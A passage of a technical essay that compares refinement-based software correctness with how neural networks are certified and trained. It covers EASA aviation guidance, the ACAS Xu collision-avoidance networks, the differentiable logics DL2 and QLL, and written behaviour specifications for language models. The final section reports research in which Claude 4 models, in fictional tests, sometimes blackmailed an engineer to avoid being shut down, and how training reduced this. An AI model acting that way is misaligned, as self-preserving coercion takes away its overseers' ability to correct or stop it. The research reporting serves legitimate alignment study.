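| Component to datasets | Checks on origin, labels, coverage and independence | Requirements on data take the place of requirements on behaviour |
| Datasets to trained network | Performance, stability and robustness tests | Statistical evidence takes the place of a derivation |
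| Trained network to software on the aircraft | Comparison with the trained network, then ordinary software assurance | Refinement resumes, with the network as the specification |

Even the top link contains a step that the refinement calculus would question. EASA describes the conditions under which the component has to work as a "refinement" of the conditions for the whole system, but it allows them to be narrower. The network might have stricter weather limits than the aircraft, for example. Narrowing a precondition removes guarantees, so by itself this is the reverse of refinement. The division becomes valid if something else takes over in the excluded weather:

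```
if conditions are within the network's limits → use the network
otherwise                                     → use the fallback
```

EASA requires developers to monitor these limits and detect inputs outside them. The argument then depends on how reliably the monitor detects such inputs, for example fog too thick for the network.

For the links through data and training, EASA asks for a numerical limit on the gap between a network's error during development and its error in operation. One bound in the guidance is

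```
gap  <  √( (d · log(2N/d) + log(1/δ)) / N )
```

Here N is the number of training examples and δ is the accepted probability that the bound fails. The VC dimension d measures how flexible the chosen family of networks is. With a million examples, d = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.23. The formula therefore allows a network with a 1% error rate in training to have a rate of up to 24% in use. EASA acknowledges that these bounds are often too loose for neural networks, and suggests using a large separate test set in the meantime. That gives the kind of guarantee derived in the previous section, which also depends on where the test examples came from.

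Failure also causes more rework than in a refinement chain, where the steps before a failed one remain proved. When a trained network fails its final test, developers change the data or the training settings and try again. EASA warns that this may invalidate the test set, because the test result has influenced the design, and developers may have to create a new one.

After training, the developers freeze the network by making its weights constants and deleting whatever was needed only for training. They then convert it to run on the aircraft's computer. EASA requires them to verify that no conversion has harmed the network's properties, for example by checking that the converted network gives the same results on the same test data, or by using formal methods. The converted network then goes through ordinary software assurance. The code now has an exact specification, which is to do what the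 frozen network does on every input, so it is correct even where it reproduces the network's mistakes.

EASA also permits small numerical differences within agreed tolerances, so this relation is looser than refinement. Refinement is transitive, so its guarantees hold across a chain of any length, but small numerical differences can add up over several conversions. Even a tiny difference can change the answer when two options have almost equal scores.

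### An unfinished standard

A joint committee of the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE has been working since 2019 on an international standard for trained components, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. In its slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), the committee says that programmers can trace source code to functional requirements, but that the low-level design a machine develops is not directly traceable to functional needs. A first ballot drew about 1,800 comments, and the committee aimed to publish in June 2026. The working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026.

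The first issue of the standard will cover only networks that learn from labelled examples and stay fixed after training. It will also go no higher than design assurance level C. The runway system would need level A, which is for software whose failure could be catastrophic, so the standard would not apply to it.

According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA is concerned that the draft puts too much weight on the development process and too little on evaluating the finished model. The concern is reasonable, because a team can follow every rule for data and training and still get a network that works badly at night, whereas following a refinement process correctly guarantees a correct program. The FAA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace have agreed on a way to certify one small network, which recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. The network is at level D, pilots can ignore its recommendations,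 and it replaces a slower conventional algorithm that gave its developers the right answer for any input.

### The ACAS Xu networks

The developers of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks had such a source too. ACAS Xu advises an unmanned aircraft to make a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or reports that the aircraft is clear of conflict. Its designers used dynamic programming to compute a large table of advisories. To save memory, developers then trained 45 small networks to reproduce the table in about a thousandth of the space. Ordinary code selects a network based on the previous advisory and the time left before the two aircraft lose vertical separation.

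Property 3 of the engineers' nine requires that the network not report "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the aircraft. The property gives a range for each of the five measurements the network receives and a condition on its answer, so a verifier can try to prove it for every combination of measurements in those ranges. Flinkow (2026) reports in *Differentiable Logic for Correct-by-Construction Neural Networks* that networks verified safe against such properties in isolation turned out to be unsafe in closed loop.

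"Closed loop" means that the network's advice changes the flight path, which changes the network's input a second later. Property 3 covers a single answer. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, examined whole encounters under assumptions that favoured the system: perfect sensors, an aircraft that followed all advice immediately, and an intruder that flew straight at constant speed.

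They rounded the positions, speeds and headings that the networks receive, which left a finite number of cases to check. Then they worked backwards from every situation in which the aircraft are within 500 feet of each other horizontally, with no vertical separation. They calculated where the aircraft could have been one second earlier and ran the networks on those situations. They kept the ones where the networks would have given the advice that leads to the near-collision. They repeated this until no earlier situations remained, which rules out that near-collision, or until the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet apart, beyond the system's range. Reaching that distance means a complete encounter leads to a near-collision. They replayed such encounters on the original system, without the rounding.

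Bak and Tran usually found a real near-collision in less than a minute. In one, the aircraft was already moving out of the way of a fast intruder coming up behind when the system turned it back into the intruder's path. Random testing was much less effective. Each batch of 1.5 million simulated encounters contained an average of 17 near-collisions when the aircraft were at the same altitude, and 0.07 when they started at different altitudes.

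Bak and Tran also proved safety under narrower conditions. If the aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, the system with rounded inputs has no near-collisions. The proof took 32 minutes and covered 3.7 million cases. It applies only if developers build the rounding into the system. Bak and Tran observe that the system then behaves like a large lookup table.

### What a proof from parts requires

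It's tempting to conclude from ACAS Xu that guarantees about trained components don't combine. To see why that doesn't follow, write ψ for the network's specification and Φ for the safety of the whole system. A proof of Φ from the parts needs two statements:

```
1.  The network satisfies ψ.
2.  For every component C that satisfies ψ,
    the system containing C satisfies Φ.
```

If ψ is property 3 alone, the second statement is false. A component could satisfy property 3 by commanding a turn when an intruder approaches from directly ahead and reporting "clear of conflict" in every other case, but the aircraft could still hit an intruder crossing from the side. Adding the other eight properties to ψ would exclude more bad components, but somebody would still have to prove the second statement for all nine together.

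Hand-written code that satisfied only property 3 could cause the same collisions, so the result is no counterexample to monotonicity. The system's requirement had not been divided among its components, a step that comes before any training. Training does matter to whether the networks introduced the collisions or reproduced them from the table. Bak and Tran analysed only the networks, and their examples suggest several causes. In one case the system commanded a turn as soon as the intruder came into range, but the aircraft was too slow to get clear, which suggests that the system's range was too short. In another the advice changed abruptly when the angle to the intruder passed from −π to π, which are the same direction but lie at opposite ends of the network's input range.

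Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry noted in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2017) that engineers had theories of compositional design for digital circuits and embedded systems, but "we do not as yet have such theories for AI-based systems". Researchers have since adapted some of these theories. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) uses assume-guarantee reasoning, in which one proves that a component has the desired property if the rest of the system satisfies an assumption, and separately proves that the rest satisfies it. According to the paper, the main difficulty is finding suitable assumptions and guarantees.

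*Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) derives a specification for the network from the safety property of the whole system. Developers write the specification once, in a language called Vehicle. Vehicle can translate it into a loss function for training, queries for a network verifier, and code for a theorem prover that handles the rest of the system. This supplies the second statement, which was missing for ACAS Xu, by the same kind of reasoning as a refinement step. The first statement still comes from training a network and checking it afterwards.

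The method needs a specification that can be applied on both sides of the boundary between the network and the other components. A requirement on an aircraft refers to distances and directions, but a verifier works only with the list of numbers that enters the network. Cordeiro and colleagues call this obstacle the embedding gap. For ACAS Xu, a few formulas convert between the two. Nobody has such formulas for camera images, such as those of the pedestrians in the previous section.

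Seshia and colleagues propose to avoid the problem by specifying the whole system instead. A requirement that a car keep a minimum distance from every object is easy to state and doesn't mention the component that recognises objects. This is a good starting point, but it gives the team training that component nothing definite to satisfy. In refinement terms, the development has an initial specification but no next step that derives one for the component. They suggest inferring an approximate specification from the component's behaviour, which helps with testing but can't support a proof. Nine years later, *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) still describes the central challenge as combining local guarantees into assurance for the whole system.

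### Inside the network

Where a network does have a specification of its own, a developer using refinement would go on dividing it, perhaps layer by layer. A network with two weights is enough to show the difficulty:

```
h = relu(w₁ · x)        y = w₂ · h        for 0 ≤ x ≤ 1
```

The function relu replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose the requirement is y ≤ 10. One way to divide it is to require h ≤ 4 from the first layer and w₂ ≤ 2.5 from the second. Since h is never negative, these two conditions imply that y is at most 2.5 × 4 = 10. The division is sound, and a programmer could develop each half separately. Now compare three settings of the weights:

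| w₁ | w₂ | Largest h | Is h ≤ 4? | Is w₂ ≤ 2.5? | Largest y | Is y ≤ 10? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.5 | 4 | yes | yes | 10 | yes |
| 5 | 1.9 | 5 | no | yes | 9.5 | yes |
| 8 | 1.25 | 8 | no | yes | 10 | yes |

Moving the weights from (4, 2.5) to (5, 1.9) breaks the first layer's condition, but the network as a whole still meets its requirement. Monotonicity guarantees that the network meets its requirement if every layer meets its condition, but it doesn't guarantee the converse.

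Plain gradient descent on the output error would not make exactly that move, because in this network it pushes two positive weights in the same direction. But it can easily break the same condition. Suppose the weights start at (4, 2), where both conditions hold, and the network is trained on one example with input 1 and target 9. The output is 8, so the squared error is 1 and the gradient is (−4, −8). With a learning rate of 0.025, the weights move to (4.1, 2.2). The output rises to 9.02 and the error almost disappears, but h can now reach 4.1.

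Programmers keep to such a condition because whoever writes the second half of a program relies on it, and may know nothing else about the first half. In training, each step adjusts the second layer to the first layer as it currently is, so nothing relies on the limit of 4. Other limits would also work as well. The weights (4, 2.5) and (8, 1.25) give the same output for every permitted input, and the requirement could be divided just as soundly into h ≤ c and w₂ ≤ 10/c for any positive number c.

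A developer could choose a new division after each step. For the weights (5, 1.9), the conditions h ≤ 5 and w₂ ≤ 2 give a valid proof. Network verifiers similarly calculate limits on hidden values from finished weights. Such conditions help prove that a network meets its requirement, but they come too late to guide its development.

Alternatively, the developer could enforce the original division by resetting w₁ to 4 and w₂ to 2.5 whenever a training step takes them higher. The guarantee would then hold after every step, but the search could never reach (5, 1.9), even though it is acceptable. In a large network, somebody would also have to choose limits for thousands of hidden values, none of which has an assigned task. Existing tools give little help with this. Cordeiro and colleagues note that VNN-LIB, the standard language for specifying the properties that network verifiers check, can't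 express properties of hidden neurons.

Contracts are more practical where designers have given a meaning to the values passed between two components, as with the distance and angle in the runway system. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* describes designs with explicit interfaces of this kind between perception, planning and control. Each interface gives engineers another place to state and check a requirement, but only if they train the components separately or keep checking the values that pass between them. If they train two components together and score only the final result, the value that used to represent the angle becomes another hidden value, and training can change what it means.

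## Turning a logical specification into a training objective

Some networks, such as those of ACAS Xu, have a formal specification, but their developers still need a way to train towards it. Gradient descent needs a number that changes gradually as the weights change, whereas a formula is either true or false. A differentiable logic supplies this number by translating each formula into a function whose value is low when the formula holds and grows as the violation gets worse.

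Training comes closest to refinement when a developer translates a logical specification into a loss, because the developer can prove facts about formulas and their losses that hold for every setting of the weights. How useful these proofs are depends on whether the losses preserve the logical order of the formulas and on what a low loss guarantees about the trained network.

### The rules of DL2

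Fischer, Balunović and colleagues (2019), in *DL2*, introduced one of the first differentiable logics designed for neural networks. Its main rules are:

```
loss(a ≤ b)     =   max(0, a − b)
loss(A and B)   =   loss(A) + loss(B)
loss(A or B)    =   loss(A) × loss(B)
```

DL2 defines the loss of a comparison as the amount by which it fails. It adds the losses of conditions joined by "and" and multiplies the losses of conditions joined by "or". Since losses are never negative, a sum is zero only if both losses are zero, and a product is zero if either one is. The loss of a whole formula is therefore zero exactly when the formula is true. DL2 has no rule for "not", so it rewrites "not a ≤ b" as "b < a", with a fixed penalty if the two sides are equal.

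Flinkow illustrates the rules with the requirement 5 ≤ f(x) ≤ 10. If the network's output f(x) is 12, the loss is

```
max(0, 5 − 12) + max(0, 12 − 10)   =   0 + 2   =   2
```

When f(x) is near 12, lowering it by any small amount lowers the loss by the same amount. Training therefore adjusts the weights to lower f(x). Once f(x) reaches 10, lowering it further no longer reduces the loss.

The rule for "or" lets developers state requirements that no label expresses. For example, Fischer and colleagues considered an image classifier with separate categories for babies, boys, women and so on. They required the total probability of these categories, p, to be either very small or very large, since a picture either shows a person or doesn't. With limits of 0.05 and 0.95, the loss between the limits is (p − 0.05) × (0.95 − p). This is highest at p = 0.5 and falls towards either limit, so training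 moves p towards the nearer one.

Most specifications also begin with "for every x" in some region. Fischer and colleagues handle this as a game. An adversary searches the region around a training example for an input that violates the formula, and the optimiser then changes the weights to lower the loss at that input. The adversary uses a gradient method too, called projected gradient descent, but it moves the input instead of the weights and returns to the region whenever a step leaves it. Developers usually add the result to the ordinary loss:

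```
average over the examples of:
   prediction loss  +  λ × (largest logical loss found near the example)
```

Such an objective can change behaviour a great deal. Flinkow reports on a network that steers a gliding drone. If the drone is just above its intended path, pitching down quickly and moving fast, the network should make it pitch up. A network trained without logic did so at none of the randomly sampled inputs. A network trained with DL2 did so at all of them, and an adversarial search found no violation in 95% of cases. However, its error on the ordinary steering task was more than three times that of the network trained without logic.

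### When a weaker formula has a higher loss

If A is true, then "A or B" is also true. In the refinement calculus, a developer may therefore replace the postcondition "A or B" with A. For training objectives to follow the same order, the weaker formula must never have the higher loss. DL2 breaks this rule. If A has a loss of 2 and B a loss of 3, "A or B" has a loss of 6, so the network appears further from satisfying the weaker formula than from satisfying A.

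The result also depends on the units, even when the formula and the network stay the same. If the developer measures both quantities in units ten times as large, the losses become 0.2 and 0.3, and their product is 0.06, which is lower than either.

The problem can distort training in ways that matter. Komendantskaya (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code*, describes a car that follows another car moving at constant speed. Let v be the speed at which the gap between them is closing. If the gap is more than v²/2B, braking at rate B or harder prevents a collision, so the network that controls the brakes has the specification

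```
gap > v²/2B   ⇒   braking ≥ B
```

According to *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems* (2023), DL2 reads "if P then Q" as "not P, or Q". The loss is therefore a product:

```
max(0, gap − v²/2B)  ×  max(0, B − braking)
```

Suppose v is 20 metres per second and B is 5 metres per second squared, so v²/2B is 40 metres. If the network brakes at 3 instead of 5, the loss is 1 × 2 = 2 when the gap is 41 metres and 60 × 2 = 120 when it is 100 metres. Training would give sixty times as much weight to the less urgent case.

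Fischer and colleagues had a related difficulty when searching for violations, because the input and output parts of the loss differed so much in size that gradient methods optimized only one of them. Where possible, they took conditions on the input out of the formula and searched only the inputs that met them. Doing the same for the car leaves max(0, B − braking) as the loss, and the condition on the gap then works like a precondition.

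Some losses do respect logical implication. *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge* (2017) treats a network's outputs as probabilities of independent yes-or-no facts and defines the loss of a formula as the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula is true. If one formula implies another, the second is true whenever the first is, so the second is at least as probable and its loss is no higher. For example, if A has probability 0.5 and B has probability 0.2, the loss of A is 0.69, while "A or B" has probability 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6 and a loss of 0.51. Logically equivalent formulas always have equal losses.

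*Understanding the Logic of Direct Preference Alignment through Logic* (2024) proves a similar result for losses that train language models on pairs of answers, one preferred to the other. But the semantic loss covers fewer kinds of constraint than DL2. Fischer and colleagues point out that it handles only constraints on output probabilities, and that it becomes intractable to compute for large formulas with many variables.

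Even a loss that ranks formulas correctly may rank networks in a way that refinement would not. Suppose f(x) should be at most 10 at two inputs, and the outputs are 13 and 10. The DL2 loss is 3 + 0 = 3. If a training step changes both outputs to 11, the loss falls to 1 + 1 = 2, although the network now violates both constraints instead of one. Taking the larger of the two losses doesn't help, because the maximum also falls, from 3 to 1.

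### What a low loss guarantees

Capucci, Atkey and colleagues (2026), in *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic*, use "adequacy" to mean the match between loss and satisfaction. A low loss should guarantee that the network satisfies the specification, and a network that satisfies it should have a low loss. DL2 has a theorem of this kind, but only for a loss of exactly zero. Capucci and colleagues consider the theorem of little use because the loss never reaches zero in practice, and the theorem doesn't explain why reducing the loss should bring the network closer to satisfying the specification.

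The first complaint is fair when the loss is averaged over thousands of examples. An average of 0.001 could come from one serious violation or a thousand slight ones, and the theorem doesn't rule out either. But the complaint goes too far for a single comparison at a single input, because every output from 5 to 10 in Flinkow's example has a loss of exactly zero.

If a developer trains on a stricter formula than the one required, a small positive loss can still guarantee that the required formula holds. Suppose f(x) must be at most 10 at 1,000 given inputs, and the training loss is the sum of max(0, f(x) − 9) over those inputs. If the sum is below 1, every term is below 1, so f(x) is below 10 at all 1,000 inputs.

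Ordinary cross-entropy has the same property. When a classifier gives a wrong answer, it assigns some other category at least as much probability as the right one, so the right one has a probability of at most one half. With logarithms to base 2, the loss on that example is then at least 1. The number of wrong answers therefore can't exceed the total loss. If the average loss over 1,000 examples is below 0.001, the total is below 1, which proves that the network gets every example right and so meets the specification "on these inputs, return these labels".

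These guarantees depend on calculating the loss at every input the specification covers. For a continuous region, training calculates it only at the inputs the adversary finds, and a loss of zero at those inputs does not show that the network satisfies the specification elsewhere in the region.

DL2 also makes violations harder for the adversary to find. Its loss is flat wherever the formula holds, so an adversary that starts from an input satisfying the formula has no gradient to follow towards a nearby violation. One remedy is to let the loss go below zero to measure by how much a constraint holds, but then it is hard to find a suitable rule for combining the losses of constraints joined by "and".

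### Three properties that "and" cannot combine

Engineers who specify the behaviour of robots over time often use signal temporal logic, or STL. It comes with a score that is positive when a requirement holds and negative when it fails, and the traditional score for "A and B" is the lower of the two scores. Varnai and Dimarogonas (2020), in *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks*, studied why this works badly as a signal for learning. If A and B both score −1 and the system improves on A alone, the lower score is still −1, so the improvement doesn't show. They wanted a rule for "and" with better behaviour, and showed that three attractive properties conflict:

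- Idempotence: "A and A" has the same score as A.
- Associativity: "(A and B) and C" has the same score as "A and (B and C)".
- Shadow-lifting: when all the parts have the same non-zero score, improving any one of them improves the whole at a positive rate.

The proof compares two sets of scores, (1, 1, 1 + ε) and (1, 1 + ε, 1 + ε), where ε is a small positive number. Associativity and idempotence allow the repeated scores in each set to be merged, so both sets reduce to (1, 1 + ε) and have the same combined score. But under shadow-lifting, raising two parts from 1 to 1 + ε improves the whole more than raising one, so the second set must score higher. Therefore no rule for combining scores can have all three properties. Later researchers call this the no-go theorem.

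In ordinary logic, a developer can repeat or regroup requirements without changing what the specification means. A differentiable logic with shadow-lifting cannot allow both, so two logically equivalent specifications may lead to different training.

| Rule for "and" | Idempotent | Associative | Shadow-lifting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower score, or higher loss | yes | yes | no |
| DL2's sum | no | yes | yes |
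| Varnai and Dimarogonas's rule for STL | yes | no | yes |
| Quantitative Linear Logic | nearly | yes | yes |

Quantitative Linear Logic, or QLL, gives up idempotence but limits the damage. Capucci and colleagues developed its theory, and Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, tested it in training. A loss of zero or less counts as true, and the rules are:

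```
loss(a ≤ b)     =   a − b
loss(A and B)   =    (1/p) · log( e^(p·loss(A)) + e^(p·loss(B)) )
loss(A or B)    =   −(1/p) · log( e^(−p·loss(A)) + e^(−p·loss(B)) )
```

The developer chooses the number p, called the hardness. As p grows, the loss for "and" approaches the higher of the two losses, and the loss for "or" approaches the lower. For any finite p, both parts of the formula affect the result. The loss for "A and A" exceeds the loss for A by (log 2)/p, which is 0.69 when p is 1 and 0.07 when p is 10.

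For the requirement 5 ≤ f(x) ≤ 10, with p = 1, the two logics give these losses:

| f(x) | Does the requirement hold? | DL2 loss | QLL loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | no | 2 | 2.0001 |
| 10 | yes, just | 0 | 0.007 |
| 9 | yes | 0 | −0.95 |
| 7.5 | yes | 0 | −1.81 |

DL2 stops adjusting the output once it reaches 10, while QLL keeps lowering it towards 7.5, the middle of the permitted range. An adversary can follow the same slope in the opposite direction to look for violations.

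Capucci and colleagues also prove an adequacy theorem that covers every value of the loss. They define the degree to which a network satisfies a formula as e to the power of minus the loss, and show that this equals the degree to which the formula is provable in their logic. Lowering the loss therefore always improves satisfaction, but partly because satisfaction is now a matter of degree. An engineer who needs a yes or no must return to the limit of infinite hardness, where the formula holds exactly when the loss is zero or less. The theorem also applies to only one input at a time. Capucci and colleagues say their present theory does not cover a "for every" over a continuous space of images, but they hope to add it later.

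### Refining one objective into another

A guarantee doesn't require an exact match between loss and satisfaction. An inequality is enough. Take two losses, L and M, and suppose that for every setting θ of the weights

```
L(θ)  ≥  M(θ)
```

M is at most L, so if training brings L down to some value, M is at most that value too. This relation is transitive, so such bounds can be chained, much as refinement steps can. The bound holds for every network of the chosen form, and a developer can prove it without training any of them.

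The translation from logic to loss also has a counterpart to monotonicity. In both DL2 and QLL, the rules for "and" and "or" never give a lower result when one of their inputs rises, so raising the loss of one part of a formula never lowers the loss of the whole. Negation is an exception because it reverses the order.

Suppose a specification requires constraints A and B to hold for every x in a region. With losses below zero for constraints that hold, the developer can write the goal as H(θ) ≤ 0 and then replace H with functions that are easier to train on:

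```
H(θ)   =   largest value over x of   max( loss(A), loss(B) )
S(θ)   =   largest value over x of   QLL's loss(A and B)
U(θ)   =   a computed upper bound on S(θ)

H(θ)  ≤  S(θ)  ≤  U(θ)
```

Capucci and colleagues prove that QLL's "and" is never below the higher of its two parts, so the first inequality holds. The second holds if the method for computing U is sound; certified training uses such bounds. If training finds weights with U(θ) ≤ 0, then H(θ) ≤ 0 and the network meets its specification. The developer has refined an exact goal into a stricter one that is easier to optimise, and has proved each step.

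QLL's "or" needs more care because it underestimates the loss, so a false statement can count as true. If A and B both have a loss of 0.5, both are false, but with p = 1 the loss of "A or B" is 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, which counts as true. The result is never more than (log 2)/p below the lower of the two losses, so the developer can add that amount to each "or" between two alternatives to recover an upper bound.

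Adversarial training introduces another problem because it uses the loss at the worst input the adversary has found, which can't exceed the largest loss in the region but may be well below it. If the largest loss is 0.4, at an input the adversary misses, and the worst loss it finds is −0.1, training proceeds as though the constraint held throughout the region. A low value of this objective therefore gives no upper bound on H, however carefully the developer chose the logic.

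### From the objective to the weights

Even with the chain of objectives, the developer still has to find weights θ with U(θ) ≤ 0. No refinement law produces such weights, and they may not exist.

An infeasible specification shows the difference. Suppose a developer requires both f(x) ≤ 5 and f(x) ≥ 10. A derivation would end without a program. In DL2, the loss is

```
max(0, f(x) − 5) + max(0, 10 − f(x))
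```

which equals 5 for every output from 5 to 10 and is higher everywhere else. Training can settle on an output of 7, which violates both requirements, and return the network.

A feasible specification can also leave a positive loss. The chosen architecture may be too small to satisfy it, or the prediction loss may favour outputs that violate it. Suppose the label is 12 and the constraint is f(x) ≤ 10. Minimising (f(x) − 12)² + λ · max(0, f(x) − 10) with λ = 1 gives an output of 11.5. The minimum moves to 10 only when λ is at least 4.

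The search may also get stuck. For example, one fuzzy logic, a logic with truth values between 0 and 1, gives "A and B" the value max(0, A + B − 1). Fischer and colleagues consider two outputs that both start at 0.2 and should both be 1. The value is 0 and stays at 0 if either output rises a little, so the gradient is zero and the search can't begin. Gradient descent on DL2's loss for the same requirement, |A − 1| + |B − 1|, raises both outputs.

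A developer usually can't tell from the final loss alone whether the specification is contradictory, the architecture is too small or the search got stuck. The first problem calls for different requirements, the second for a larger network and the third for another attempt.

### Attacks and proofs in the QLL experiments

Since the objective guarantees so little about the weights, researchers have to judge the value of a differentiable logic largely by experiment. Flinkow and colleagues compared QLL with DL2, STL and four fuzzy logics, and with training that used no logic. They trained small image classifiers with five random seeds for each setting and did not tune the training separately for each logic. At every step they scaled the logical loss so that its gradient was half as long as that of the prediction loss.

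They then evaluated the networks with an attack that searched for violations near each test image. For a random sample of the test images, they also used a verifier called Marabou to try to prove that no such violation existed, with a limit of 30 seconds per attempt.

One specification concerned MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The right digit had to keep the highest score when every pixel changed by up to 0.2, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. Some of the results, as average percentages over the five seeds, were:

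| Logic used in training | Accuracy | Attack found no violation | Verifier proved there was none | Verifier ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel (fuzzy) | 97.5 | 94.7 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| STL | 97.7 | 68.5 | 0.0 | 4.0 |
| DL2 | 97.1 | 70.4 | 10.4 | 26.4 |
| QLL | 96.1 | 67.7 | 46.0 | 30.0 |

The other fuzzy logics and the networks trained without logic also had a verified rate of zero. QLL was the worst of the four in the table when judged by attacks, but clearly the best when judged by proofs.

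The attack scores were misleading because each network was attacked with the same loss that had trained it. A loss with poor gradients trains the network badly and also produces a weak attack, which hides the poor training. When Flinkow and colleagues attacked the networks with QLL's loss instead, the score for Gödel logic fell from 94.7% to 0.3%, and the score for DL2 from 70.4% to 23.1%.

Results varied widely between seeds, with a standard deviation of 23.2 points for QLL and 21.6 points for DL2. DL2 averaged only 10.4% over five runs, so a spread that wide means that one run reached at least 46% and the other four had almost no proofs between them. DL2 could therefore match QLL's average, but it rarely did.

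Another specification used Fashion-MNIST, a collection of pictures of clothes and shoes. When pixels changed by up to 0.1, a picture of clothing still had to score higher for its own category than for any kind of footwear, and a picture of footwear higher for its own category than for any kind of clothing. With a hardness of 1, QLL reached a verified rate of 97.4%, compared with 31.0% for DL2 and at most 28.4% for STL. Other hardness values gave QLL between 87% and 90%. Its accuracy at the best setting was 84.4%, three points below that of training without logic. DL2's verified rate was low even though the attack on its networks had found no violation for 99.8% of the images.

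QLL's rule for "and" doesn't explain all of its advantage. In a simpler test on MNIST, the score of the correct digit only had to stay above a fixed threshold. This formula is a single comparison without "and" or "or", yet QLL and STL both reached 93.4%, while DL2 reached 24.2%. Unlike DL2, QLL and STL allow losses below zero, so much of the benefit probably comes from continuing to train after a constraint holds.

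Flinkow and colleagues describe the experiments as demonstrations, too small to reflect real applications. They also say they have not proved a bound relating the loss to satisfaction of the specification. Such a bound would save a lot of time, because verification took almost nine days of computing, while training took less than four.

### Vehicle and the cycle of retraining

A developer who trains on one formula and verifies another may get a confusing result. The two MNIST specifications are similar, but a network can keep the right digit's score above the 0.7 threshold while giving a wrong digit a score of 0.9. Training on the threshold alone doesn't penalize that error.

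The specification language Vehicle avoids such mismatches by using one specification for both purposes. For a digit classifier, the developer declares the network as a function from images to ten scores. The developer then defines what it means for the network to choose a label and which changes to an image count as small, and states that no small change may alter the label. Vehicle checks that the definitions fit together before translating them for training, verification and theorem proving. In Komendantskaya's example, the verifier would establish that the network brakes hard enough, and the theorem prover would show that the car therefore never hits the one in front.

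A theorem prover can check proofs about the translation itself. Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues used the prover Rocq to define DL2, STL and several fuzzy logics and check their properties (*A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory*, 2026). In the process they corrected errors in published work, including missing parts of proofs about shadow-lifting. Verifiers can have bugs too. Komendantskaya describes how Marabou can record evidence for its results, which a smaller program then checks, and how researchers proved one such checker correct.

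With these tools, developers follow a cycle known as continuous verification. They train the network on the loss, run the verifier and, if the property fails, repeat both steps. The cycle isn't correct by construction in the sense used for refinement, because the guarantee comes from a separate proof at the end. The logical loss makes that proof more likely to succeed. Flinkow's talk nevertheless places this work under the heading of "correct-by-construction" networks.

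Each round of retraining changes the weights that the earlier proofs depended on, so the verifier has to start again. The cycle also has no variant to guarantee that it ends. A new round may leave more violations than the last. Developers stop when the verifier succeeds or they run out of time.

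## From a written behaviour specification to a trained language model

Specifications for large language models are long documents in ordinary English, unlike the formulas in the previous section. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the character and conduct the company wants from its Claude models. OpenAI's Model Spec, which first appeared in 2024, combines background values with explicit rules. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* presents the Spec as a shared framework for training, evaluation and governance.

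A written behaviour specification, unlike a dataset, covers situations that nobody has recorded. But gradient descent can't use it directly, so developers convert it into examples and scores, train the model on those, and compare the trained model's behaviour with the specification.

| Link | What should hold | Who or what checks it | When a failure would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document to training examples | The examples obey the document and convey everything it requires | Mostly other language models | Bad examples may show before training, missing ones only after it |
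| Document to grader | A high score implies that the answer obeys the document | People who label sample answers | Before training, if the sample contains such a case |
| Scores to parameters | The new model obeys the document at least as well as the old one | Nobody, for a single update | At the next evaluation, or in use |
| Trained model to evaluation | A model that passes obeys the document in use | Developers and outside auditors | Only if a test resembles the failure |

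One clause of the constitution is short enough to follow through the chain. A business that builds a product on Claude, called an operator, may have the model answer under another name. Even then, the model must not deny being an AI to a user who sincerely wants to know. Written as a specification statement, this is roughly:

```
answer:[ the user sincerely asks whether this is an AI,
         the answer does not deny it ]
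```

The postcondition is easy to check by reading the answer, but the precondition is harder to check because it depends on whether the user is sincere. Someone who asks Claude to play a human detective, and then asks the detective "Are you human?", is probably still role-playing.

### Contradictions in the document

A derivation stops when a specification is infeasible. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for parts of the Model Spec that no answer could satisfy. They used language models to write more than 300,000 requests that each set two values against each other. In one, a user wants a paragraph promising a company's board, with no caveats, that a move to cloud computing will halve its IT costs. Twelve models answered the requests, and the team measured how much their answers differed. Three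 of the twelve, one of them an OpenAI model, then judged whether the five OpenAI models' answers obeyed the Model Spec.

In a random sample, all five models failed on 1.1% of requests. Among requests where the OpenAI models' answers differed strongly, all five failed on 5.1%. When five different answers all break the rules, there may be no acceptable answer. For example, one rule is to assume that users have good intentions, while others restrict dangerous information. If a request could come from a researcher or from someone planning harm, helping may break one rule and refusing another.

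This suggests that no answer could satisfy every rule, but it doesn't prove it, since a sixth answer might have done so. The evidence is even weaker when the models agree. All five refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although the Model Spec asks models to present views from across the spectrum of opinion. Zhang and colleagues interpret the refusals as a sign of conflicting rules, but they could also have occurred because training failed to instil a clear rule.

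The identity clause can also conflict with operators' instructions, though less severely. Claude should generally follow those instructions, but an operator might tell it to pose as a human employee. The clause is meant to take priority, so an acceptable answer exists, but the model has to learn that priority.

### Correct examples can teach too little

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic turns its constitution into training data. The researchers were trying to correct a fault in the Claude 4 models, which sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. They first collected about 10,000 transcripts of similar situations and used a language model to remove any in which the assistant took the unethical option. Fine-tuning on the rest reduced the rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%, even though every example showed the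 right choice.

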